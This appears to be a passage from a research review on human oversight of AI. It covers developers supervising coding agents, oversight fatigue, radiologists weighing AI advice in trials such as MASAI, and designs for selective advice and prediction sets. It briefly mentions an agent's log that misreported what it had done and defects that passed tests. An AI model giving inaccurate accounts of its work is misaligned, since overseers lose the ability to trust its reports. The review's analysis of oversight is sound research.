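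This may also explain why the flowchart did badly in the Microsoft study. A diagram helps people notice a missing or wrongly connected step, but not a sensible-looking step that the agent did badly. The studies also differed in what people could see without the diagram. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with a chat window that showed little of the process, while the people with the flowchart could already open the full trace.

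Accuracy also seemed to depend on how people combined the evidence. Those who looked only at the final output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the workflow were wrong in both sessions. Those who looked at both without comparing them were right in 4 of 8 sessions, while those who cross-checked, for example by comparing the output with the original request, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have been more likely to cross-check, so asking everyone to cross-check might help less than these figures suggest.

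Every job in Wu and colleagues' experiment contained an error. A reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so the experiment couldn't test whether the diagram would make people reject correct work. This limitation matters more as agents improve, because more of the work people review will be correct.

### How developers divide the work of oversight

Experiments usually give people one result to review, but programmers who work with agents every day spread their oversight over the whole job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They found four kinds of oversight work:

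1. **Setting limits beforehand.** Developers write standing instructions, describe the project and list actions that the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files.
2. **Planning together.** They revise a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces and sometimes write a crucial part of the code themselves.
3. **Watching the agent work.** They read its log or stop it when it goes off course.
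4. **Reviewing the result.** They read the changes, run tests and ask for corrections.

Developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched the agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave it small jobs that it finished quickly. Splitting a job up is another way to shorten the interval between checks. Reviewing a small, complete piece of work and testing it separately is easier than approving a single command without knowing where it leads. Newer agents can work for much longer, so developers' habits from mid-2025 may not suit them.

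When planning, developers didn't always know how much detail an agent needed, and explaining a job fully could take so long that using the agent was no longer worthwhile. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed something else. Checking time therefore grows with the amount of work and the number of corrections, whereas the square-root formula assumes it is fixed.

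Developers responded with shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Many skimmed the output for anything that looked odd. When working with an unfamiliar programming library or language, some trusted the agent, even though they were least able to notice a mistake there.

These shortcuts are reasonable ways to save effort, but they can fail, as the experiments show. The log that listed three items in a pizza order did not match what the agent had done. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had passed the compulsory tests. Tests are a good substitute for reading the code only if they cover the requirements, and several developers acknowledged that this shortcut depends on how good the tests are.

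Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" when building a quick demonstration whose design didn't matter. Adjusting effort this way is closer to what the cost-benefit account recommends than following one rule for every job. But the developers were describing their own behavior in interviews, and nobody measured how many errors they missed with each approach.

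### Mental fatigue from overseeing AI

The time each check takes doesn't measure how tired people are by the end of the day. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. Some described a "buzzing" feeling, headaches and trouble concentrating.

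Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* reports that work involving a lot of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that workers with brain fry also reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious.

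These findings are self-reported, and the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may oversee more AI tools and also be more tired for other reasons, and those who are already exhausted may find oversight harder. The 14% figure comes from a question about whether people had ever had such fatigue from using or overseeing AI, so it could include people who had felt it only once, while using a chatbot. Several authors work at Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

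Still, fatigue from oversight is plausible. Help Net Security describes a senior engineering manager who was switching between several tools and checking their output, and who found that managing them had displaced work on the actual problem. By contrast, workers who used AI to spend less time on routine tasks reported less burnout. What people do with AI may therefore matter more than how much they use it, though this evidence too is only correlational. To test whether oversight causes fatigue, a company could randomly vary how many agents each person supervises, then measure their fatigue and the errors they miss over several weeks.

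## Evidence from medical image reading

Most of the experiments on AI advice described so far used novices, whose mistakes did little harm. Many radiologists already work with AI, so studies of them show whether the same problems affect trained professionals.

In a radiology department, an AI can advise on every image, in which case a radiologist still reads them all and also has the AI's opinion to consider. Alternatively, it can sort the images by whether they need one reader, two readers or special attention. Wrong advice can mislead a radiologist who would otherwise have been right, while a sorting error can remove the second reader who would have caught a mistake.

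Some systems only add cases for people to review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

### Advice on every chest X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes they saw neither. They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI gave only a probability for each condition and had no access to the clinical history.

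Some radiologists read different patients in each condition of the experiment. Others read the same patients with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the AI's predictions changed each radiologist's estimates. Most repeat readings took place at least two weeks after the earlier reading, to give the radiologists time to forget it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the same probabilities. They counted a condition as present if the average of their estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. The main results cover two broad categories: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

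By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with a condition from those without it. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have been better than 86% of them. But giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate:

| | Without AI or clinical history | Change with AI | Change with clinical history |
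|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the expert panel (0 to 1) | 0.226 | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.009 |
| Average gap from the AI's prediction (0 to 1) | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

The radiologists moved their estimates nearly a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions and took about 4% longer when they had its advice, but on average their accuracy did not change.

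Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's estimated probability of disease made radiologists more accurate when that probability was very low, but less accurate when it was middling. The AI also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure and harm those who were confident that nothing was wrong. This evidence is weaker because some of the confident estimates were probably extreme by chance and would have become less extreme on a second reading even without AI.

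The AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the expert panel with the average opinion of other participants who had the clinical history, the AI was better than only 43% of radiologists. The AI dates from 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to how current systems compare, though the finding that people combine advice badly may remain true for longer.

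### How radiologists weighed the AI against their own judgement

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source, using a model similar to Rastogi and colleagues' model of anchoring. In simplified form, it is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(advice ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The advice ratio again measures how strongly the AI's prediction points to the condition. Perfect weighting means *b* = *d* = 1 and a ratio that counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring on its answer.

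Underweighting good advice should make it less helpful, not harmful. The harm came from a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow gives one patient a 10% chance of having it. The AI's prediction is 30%. Under the fitted model, the radiologist treats this as new evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate, and raises the estimate to about 15%. But the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow, and would then add very little information. A prediction of only 30% could even be a reason to lower the estimate, if the AI usually gives much higher figures when such a shadow is a sign of the condition. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their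 estimates on average, while ideally combining their own assessments with the AI's predictions would have lowered them.

### Why Agarwal and colleagues would split the cases

Because of these mistakes, a radiologist and an AI together rarely do better than the better of the two alone. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its advice helps the radiologist, but the AI alone is even more accurate and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction.

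Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide patients between radiologists and AI when checking X-rays for airspace opacity, assuming that each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should assess nearly all patients alone. Even if a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists should handle only 51% of patients, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, the most accurate split would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient.

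The calculation considers one condition at a time, but an X-ray can be clear for one condition and doubtful for another, and a radiologist who has to read it anyway saves little time by skipping part of it. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment, though they might read differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy ones. If training could teach radiologists to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, joint decisions would be best for many more patients. The results are a good argument against showing every prediction to every radiologist, but a weaker argument for letting this AI decide alone.

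### Seeing the AI's reading first or second

One possible remedy is to make radiologists commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of 40 dogs. For each image, they judged whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

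| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
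| X-rays on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

As in the experiments with novices, answering first made people agree less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have been 93% accurate, better than either group and nearly as good as the AI (94%).

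Evidence of anchoring is clearer around 60% AI confidence, the level at which the screen flagged a finding with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of findings just below that level and 48% just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The effect was mostly confined to less serious findings. When the AI flagged something critical, the two groups reported it about equally often.

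Answering first did not seem to take longer, which surprised the researchers. But reading speeds varied so much that a study of this size could have missed a difference of more than a minute per X-ray. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the advice, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The extra step may have added little time because they mostly ignored the advice.

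Here too, perceived speed did not match reading time. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first rated whether it made them faster at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who answered first, though both took a similar time to read the images.

### Sorting mammograms in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. In the trial, this continued for half of the women, while an AI called Transpara sorted the examinations of the other half. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

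1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI gave 7.2% of examinations a 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the images themselves before turning the marks on.
4. The AI singled out roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

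So the AI advised radiologists as well as sorting cases. They could see its risk score from the start, but saw its marks only after their own reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was not.

Most cancers are in the small group of examinations that still get two readers, which limits the risk of removing the second reader from the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of them.

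Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the trial's final results after two years of follow-up. They added the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Combined with the earlier results and the counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, they give this picture:

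| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not call back.

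The estimated rate of interval cancers, the trial's measure of missed cancers, was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show a reduction.

AI-supported screening also found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, so most of the extra cancers are more likely to have been found early than to be harmless. Results from the next screening round would help settle this.

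Radiologists did well with an AI's help in MASAI, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues. The trial tested the whole procedure, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the sorting, the scores or the marks. The marks may also have been easier to use than a bare probability, because a circle around a 5-millimetre lump shows the radiologist where to look. The radiologists also kept using their own judgement, calling back only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group despite the instruction to call back all but the obvious errors.

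### Time per image and total workload

MASAI counted readings, not minutes. To get total reading time, a hospital has to multiply the number of readings by the time each one takes, and the two can move in opposite directions. These invented figures start from 1,000 mammograms that two radiologists read at 60 seconds each:

| | Readings | Time per reading | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mammograms, two readers, no AI | 2,000 | 60 seconds | 33.3 hours |
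| 1,000 mammograms, AI sends 7% to two readers and the rest to one | 1,070 | 75 seconds | 22.3 hours |
| 1,160 mammograms, two readers, AI advises on all of them | 2,320 | 54 seconds | 34.8 hours |

Sorting cuts total time by a third, even though each reading takes 25% longer. With advice on every image, each reading is 10% faster, but total time rises because the hospital takes on 16% more mammograms. With MASAI's actual numbers, readings in the AI group could have taken about 80% longer on average before the time saving disappeared.

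The 44% reduction in readings probably overstates the reduction in time, because the readings that sorting removes tend to be quick. Suppose a high-risk mammogram takes three minutes to read and any other takes one. If 7.2% are high-risk, sorting cuts the number of readings by 46% but total time by only 41%. The average reading gets 11% longer, although each mammogram takes as long to read as before.

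The number of scans each radiologist reads can also change for reasons other than sorting. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, diagnostic speed stayed about the same, while the average number of scans per radiologist each month nearly doubled. The total number of scans rose by only 16%, so either the work became concentrated among fewer radiologists or the average reflects some other change in who read what. If speed here means reading time, radiologists on average spent nearly twice as long on these scans each month, which a measure of time per scan would not show.

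Those radiologists also rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Alert fatigue would normally make people dismiss more warnings. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Patient deaths did not change, but so many other things affect deaths that this can't rule out a small increase in missed or false diagnoses.

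False alarms take time too, even when radiologists correctly reject them. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, one radiologist complained of "time searching for something" that turned out not to be there. Nearly half of the AI's flags were wrong, or about 1.7 per X-ray. The researchers did not time these searches, but at 10 seconds each, they would take up about 9% of the average reading time.

MASAI also had many false alarms. Of the 3,800 high-risk examinations (score 10), at least 91% did not lead to a cancer diagnosis at screening. If each false alarm took every reader an extra minute, that would add about 115 hours for the high-risk examinations and roughly 180 hours for those with scores of 8 or 9, which also had marks but only one reader. At a minute per reading, the 48,444 readings that sorting avoided would have taken about 807 hours. Sorting would still have saved around 500 hours,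 because most examinations had no marks to check and no second reader.

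## Choosing how much effort to ask for, case by case

In the Swedish screening trial, a second reader checked about 7% of mammograms in the AI group. Designers of other systems can ration effort the same way by adding a step only where it is likely to improve the decision. They need to know how often the AI is wrong, how much the extra step helps in those cases, and how much harm it does when the AI is right.

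### When an added step is worthwhile

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong. Let *g* be the accuracy that the step gains on wrong advice, and *h* the accuracy that it loses on right advice. Then

net gain = *qg* − (1 − *q*)*h*

and the step is worthwhile when

net gain × cost of an error > cost of the added time

In the meal experiment, steps that made people think before accepting the AI's suggestion gave *g* = 0.19 and, less certainly, *h* = 0.05. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the net gain was 0.25 × 0.19 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one more right answer per 100 meals. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the same step would lead to 2.6 fewer right answers per 100. The break-even point is

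*q* = *h* / (*g* + *h*) = 0.05 / 0.24 = 0.21

So even ignoring the time the step takes, adding it to every case would help only if the AI erred in more than about one case in five. This figure is rough. If the true value of *h* were close to zero, the step would almost always help, and if it were 0.10, the step would help only if the AI erred in more than a third of cases.

Time raises the threshold. Suppose the step takes 30 seconds and the person earns $60 an hour, so that each use costs 50 cents:

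| Cost of an error | The step is worthwhile if the AI is wrong in more than |
|---|---|
| $2 | (never worthwhile) |
| $5 | 63% of cases |
| $20 | 31% of cases |
| $100 | 23% of cases |
| $10,000 | 21% of cases |

Higher stakes alone can't push the threshold below 21%, because the step also causes errors, and those become more harmful too. The threshold falls below 21% only when accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to 5%, ignoring the time the step takes.

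### Why better AI favours selective steps

Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and a warning marks 100 cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors. At the meal experiment's rates, adding the step to all 1,000 cases would result in 38 fewer right answers overall. Adding it only to the marked cases would result in about two more, and people would do the step a tenth as often. Even if the warning marked exactly the 50 errors, the gain would be fewer than ten right answers, because the step corrects only about one error in five. Selecting cases well therefore avoids most of the harm, but large gains would also require a more effective step.

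The values of *g* and *h* may change as errors become rare. People who see an AI succeed repeatedly may start clicking through the step, which would lower *g*. The programmers who reviewed AI-written code seemed to relax after even one correct task. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot, which would lower *g* too. But people may also learn that the AI is usually right and stop rejecting its good advice, which would lower *h*.

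The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *g* to *h*. If both halve, it stays at 21%. If only *g* falls, to 0.05, it rises to 50%, and if only *h* falls, to 0.01, it drops to 5%. The meal experiment can't show which of these changes is more likely, because its AI was wrong equally often for everyone. A company that installs a much better model should measure *g* and *h* again.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

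A designer can also hide advice that probably won't help, rather than add a step. Noti and Chen tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They asked online workers to predict how likely a defendant was to break the terms of their pretrial release, a prediction that American judges make with an algorithm's help. The workers first gave their own estimate, from 0% to 100%, and a second model then determined whether they saw the algorithm's estimate. If they saw it, they could revise their own.

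This second model took as input a description of the defendant (without race or gender), the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment to recognise cases where the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's. It showed the algorithm's advice when it predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate than the person.

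In the main experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants. The linear score in the table is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Someone who estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who keeps to the terms gets a linear score of 0.70 and a quadratic score of 0.91. "Right timing" means showing the advice only when the algorithm was closer to the truth.

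| When people saw the advice | Right timing | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the model expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |
| (Algorithm alone) | – | about 0.60 | about 0.80 |

People who saw advice selectively did better than people who always saw it. The model achieved more than half of the improvement possible with perfect timing on the linear score, but only a fifth on the quadratic score, where the algorithm alone still did better.

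Selective advice also seems to have preserved people's skill at choosing which defendants to rate as zero risk. The algorithm never gave a rating of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost never did either. People who received selective advice gave zero to 11% of defendants, about as often as people without advice, and these ratings were more accurate than their others.

The method saves less effort than it might appear to. The model showed the advice for only 37% of defendants, but people still had to make their own estimate for every defendant, because that estimate was one of the model's inputs. A system meant to spare people that work would have to predict the AI's errors from the case alone.

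### Choosing support for each person

The best kind of help can also differ between people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called Modiste that starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of help suits them. It uses the current question and the person's record of right and wrong answers with each kind of help. In the more successful of two versions, it finds the most similar questions the person has already answered, calculates the person's error rate on them with each kind of help, and chooses the kind with the lowest rate. It also gives some weight to trying kinds of help it has little data on.

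For example, if someone got one of five similar maths questions wrong when working alone, but three of five wrong after seeing a language model's answer, Modiste would tend to hide the model's answer on the next similar question.

Bhatt and colleagues tried this with 80 people on two tasks:

- **Naming animals in pictures.** People worked alone, saw a model's prediction or saw how several other people had labelled the picture. The researchers had corrupted the pictures so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. By the last ten pictures, people using the better version of Modiste made fewer errors than people with any fixed kind of help.
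- **Answering questions on maths, biology, computer science and US foreign policy.** People worked alone or saw answers from an early OpenAI model. Those using Modiste did better than people working alone, but no better than people who always saw the model's answers.

The first result comes from groups of only five people, on a task designed to make personal choices useful. The second result is probably more typical. Most participants did better with the language model on every kind of question, so there was little to personalise, and there would be even less with a current model. But Modiste did learn to hide the model's maths answers from some people who were good at maths.

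Modiste also needs the right answer soon after each decision to update the person's record. A quiz can supply it, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower will default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Rewarding accuracy now or learning later

A system that chooses how to help people also needs a goal. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two goals, getting the current decision right and helping people decide well without AI later. People chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible. They could get no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that showed both.

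Reinforcement learning is a way of finding out from past rewards which action works best in each situation. Here, the situation had five parts:

- whether the person was high or low in Need for Cognition
- which consideration decided the case, such as safety or the fictional person's goal
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done on that consideration so far
- how much the person knew at the start

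This makes 64 possible situations. From 142 people who had received randomly chosen kinds of help, the researchers estimated the reward for each kind in each situation:

reward = (1 − λ) × (current answer is right) + λ × (later answer without AI is right)

The system then picked the type of help with the highest expected reward. Suppose people get 80% of answers right now and 60% later when shown a recommendation, but 70% both times when shown only an explanation. With λ = 0 the system would show the recommendation, with λ = 1 it would show only the explanation, and with λ = 0.5 the two would tie.

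In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those using the version that rewarded current accuracy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, users of this version who were high in Need for Cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but the second experiment didn't replicate this. The learning version never did significantly better than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Accuracy and learning can also conflict. In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more when they always got an explanation without a recommendation, but they also overrelied more on the AI.

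The accuracy result has a serious limitation, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The system had perfect information about whether the AI was right, so *q* in the decision rule was always 0 or 1. The accuracy version mostly showed recommendations or explanations when the AI was right, and often hid the AI's advice when it was wrong. Even so, the 75% is well below the roughly 88% that people would have scored if they had seen and followed every correct recommendation and done as well as people alone on the rest.

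### When the estimate is wrong

In ordinary use, a system has to guess *q*, and some wrong guesses do much more harm than others. The meal experiment gives approximate accuracies for three designs, which lead to a simple schedule if time is ignored:

| Design | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Accuracy when the AI is right | Best if the AI's chance of error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the advice | 8% | 72% | below 21% |
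| Make people think first | 27% | 67% | 21% to 55% |
| Hide the advice | 49% | 40% | above 55% |

If the true chance of error is 10%, the system should simply show the advice, which gives an expected accuracy of 66%. If the system overestimates that chance as 40%, it makes people think first, and accuracy falls to 63%. If it overestimates the chance as 60%, it hides the advice, and accuracy falls to 41%. Making people think first is therefore a useful hedge when a designer doesn't trust the estimate, although it takes more time than showing the advice.

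Noti and Chen tested an uninformed guess by showing one group the advice at random times. This group scored lower on the quadratic measure than people who always saw the advice, and no better on the linear one. When people in the random group saw the advice, they moved about 77% of the way towards it on average, compared with 32% for people who always saw it. Because of this scarcity effect, a selective system that shows bad advice may mislead people more than one that shows everything.

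Errors in cases the system marks as safe are the hardest to notice, because nobody reviews those cases carefully. A company can have reviewers carefully check a random sample of them. If the reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This takes time, but without it the company would have to rely on the system's own predictions of where its errors are.

### Advice on request and the right to overrule

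Selective systems reduce a person's autonomy by deciding whether they see the advice. Advice on request gives that choice back, but some people use it much more often than others. When Buçinca and colleagues offered advice behind a button, people high in Need for Cognition opened it 52% of the time and people low in it only 21%. If an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases and people open its advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, the first group would see 39 correct recommendations. The second would see only 16, so people who seldom click would get little help from the AI.

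Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not their managers, should set the goals of a system that chooses how much effort to ask for. They also argue that users should decide which personal information the system may use, since an employer could misuse a record of which workers dislike thinking.

The same formula applies to the right to overrule the AI. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *g* the share of its wrong answers that people correct by overruling it, and *h* the share of its right answers that they overrule by mistake. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and people correct 40% of those, the right to overrule improves accuracy only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.8% of its right answers. As AI improves, people have to be more precise about when they overrule it for overruling to raise accuracy.

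### Narrowing the options

A prediction set is a short list of possible answers. An AI that can't make out a blurry picture might reduce sixteen categories to cat, dog and bear, and leave the person to choose. If people have to choose from the list,

accuracy = (share of lists that contain the right answer) × (accuracy on those lists)

A shorter list makes the choice easier but is more likely to omit the right answer. Suppose long lists contain the right answer 98% of the time and people then choose it 85% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 83%. With shorter lists that contain it 92% of the time, people might choose it 93% of the time when it is there, for an overall accuracy of 86%. A list of one leaves the person no choice, so overall accuracy is the same as the AI's.

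A method called conformal prediction lets designers control how often the lists omit the right answer. Designers run the AI on examples with known answers, record the confidence it assigned to each right answer, and set a cut-off that most of the right answers pass. New lists then include every answer above the cut-off.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared forced and free choice using about 194,000 judgements of distorted pictures by 2,751 people. Under forced choice, people had to pick from the AI's list of categories, while under free choice they could also click "Other" and choose any of the sixteen categories. Alone, people were right 76% of the time and the AI 85%. Forced choice was more accurate than free choice at every list length worth using.

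To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez looked at what happened when people were free to choose answers outside the list. People got the answer wrong when the list contained it more often than they found the right answer when the list omitted it. This fits the idea that people used their freedom badly, but the errors presumably include wrong answers picked from the list, which restricting people to the list would not prevent. A better test would count only the errors people made by choosing an answer outside a list that contained the right one.

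The task also favoured forced choice, because everything people needed was in the picture and the AI saw the same picture. A doctor may know something the AI doesn't, such as that a patient has just returned from abroad, and having to choose from a list could stop the doctor from using that knowledge. So while the experiment is good evidence that freedom to overrule the AI can lower accuracy, it is weak evidence for taking that freedom away from professionals.

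### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 76 of 100 patients correctly, and a forced list raises this to 84. The list might have corrected ten mistakes and caused two new ones. Those two patients would have had the right diagnosis without the system, and they might reasonably object that the higher average didn't help them.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and propose a way to limit it. They assume that shortening a list never turns a right choice into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on it. Then

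harm = share of cases where the person is right alone and the list omits the right answer

A designer can estimate this from answers that people gave without help, before anyone uses the system. The designer picks a limit, such as 5%, and makes the lists long enough that

(number of harmed cases in the test + 1) / (number of test cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 120 test cases, a 5% limit allows five harmed cases and a 1% limit allows none. Straitouri and colleagues found that in the picture data, every setting that narrowed the options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. A designer who wants very little harm therefore has to accept more errors overall.

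The assumption is plausible but impossible to test, because nobody can watch the same person make the same choice with two different lists. Under a weaker, testable assumption, the method gives only a range for the harm, and the range is often wide. The measure also counts all errors as equally bad and doesn't record who suffers them, so the average harm could be low even if one group is harmed often.

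A limit on the harm a system may cause is also hard to justify in every case. In the example above, refusing to use the list would spare two patients a wrong diagnosis but leave ten others with one. Counting only the harm to those two favours whatever people did before the system arrived. A limit makes most sense where professionals have a special duty not to make things worse, and less where a missed diagnosis is equally bad whoever causes it.

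Average scores can also hide a change in the type of error. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low-risk, compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have behaved well compared with releasing someone who would break their terms, and accuracy scores don't measure that.

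Finally, a high joint score may conceal a loss of skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly without AI and calculating

drift = change in accuracy without AI ÷ time between tests

If a team's joint accuracy stays at 90% while the person's own accuracy falls from 80% to 74% in a year, the drift is minus half a percentage point per month. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation that assumed skills can fade, so their results are not evidence that skills do fade. Measuring drift is still sensible wherever people are supposed to catch the AI's errors, because someone who can no longer do the task is unlikely to notice when the AI does it badly.

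### When to divide the cases

All these methods still leave the final decision to the person. The alternative is to let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. Whether this is better depends on how much people and AI gain from working together, which Di Santi and Florida measure as

collaborative gain = (joint accuracy − accuracy of the better one alone) ÷ accuracy of the better one alone

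In the meal experiment, people in the forcing designs scored 57%, which is 24% lower than the 75% the AI would have scored alone. In the first exercise experiment, people high in Need for Cognition scored 5% higher than the AI would have alone, but that system had information about when the AI was wrong.

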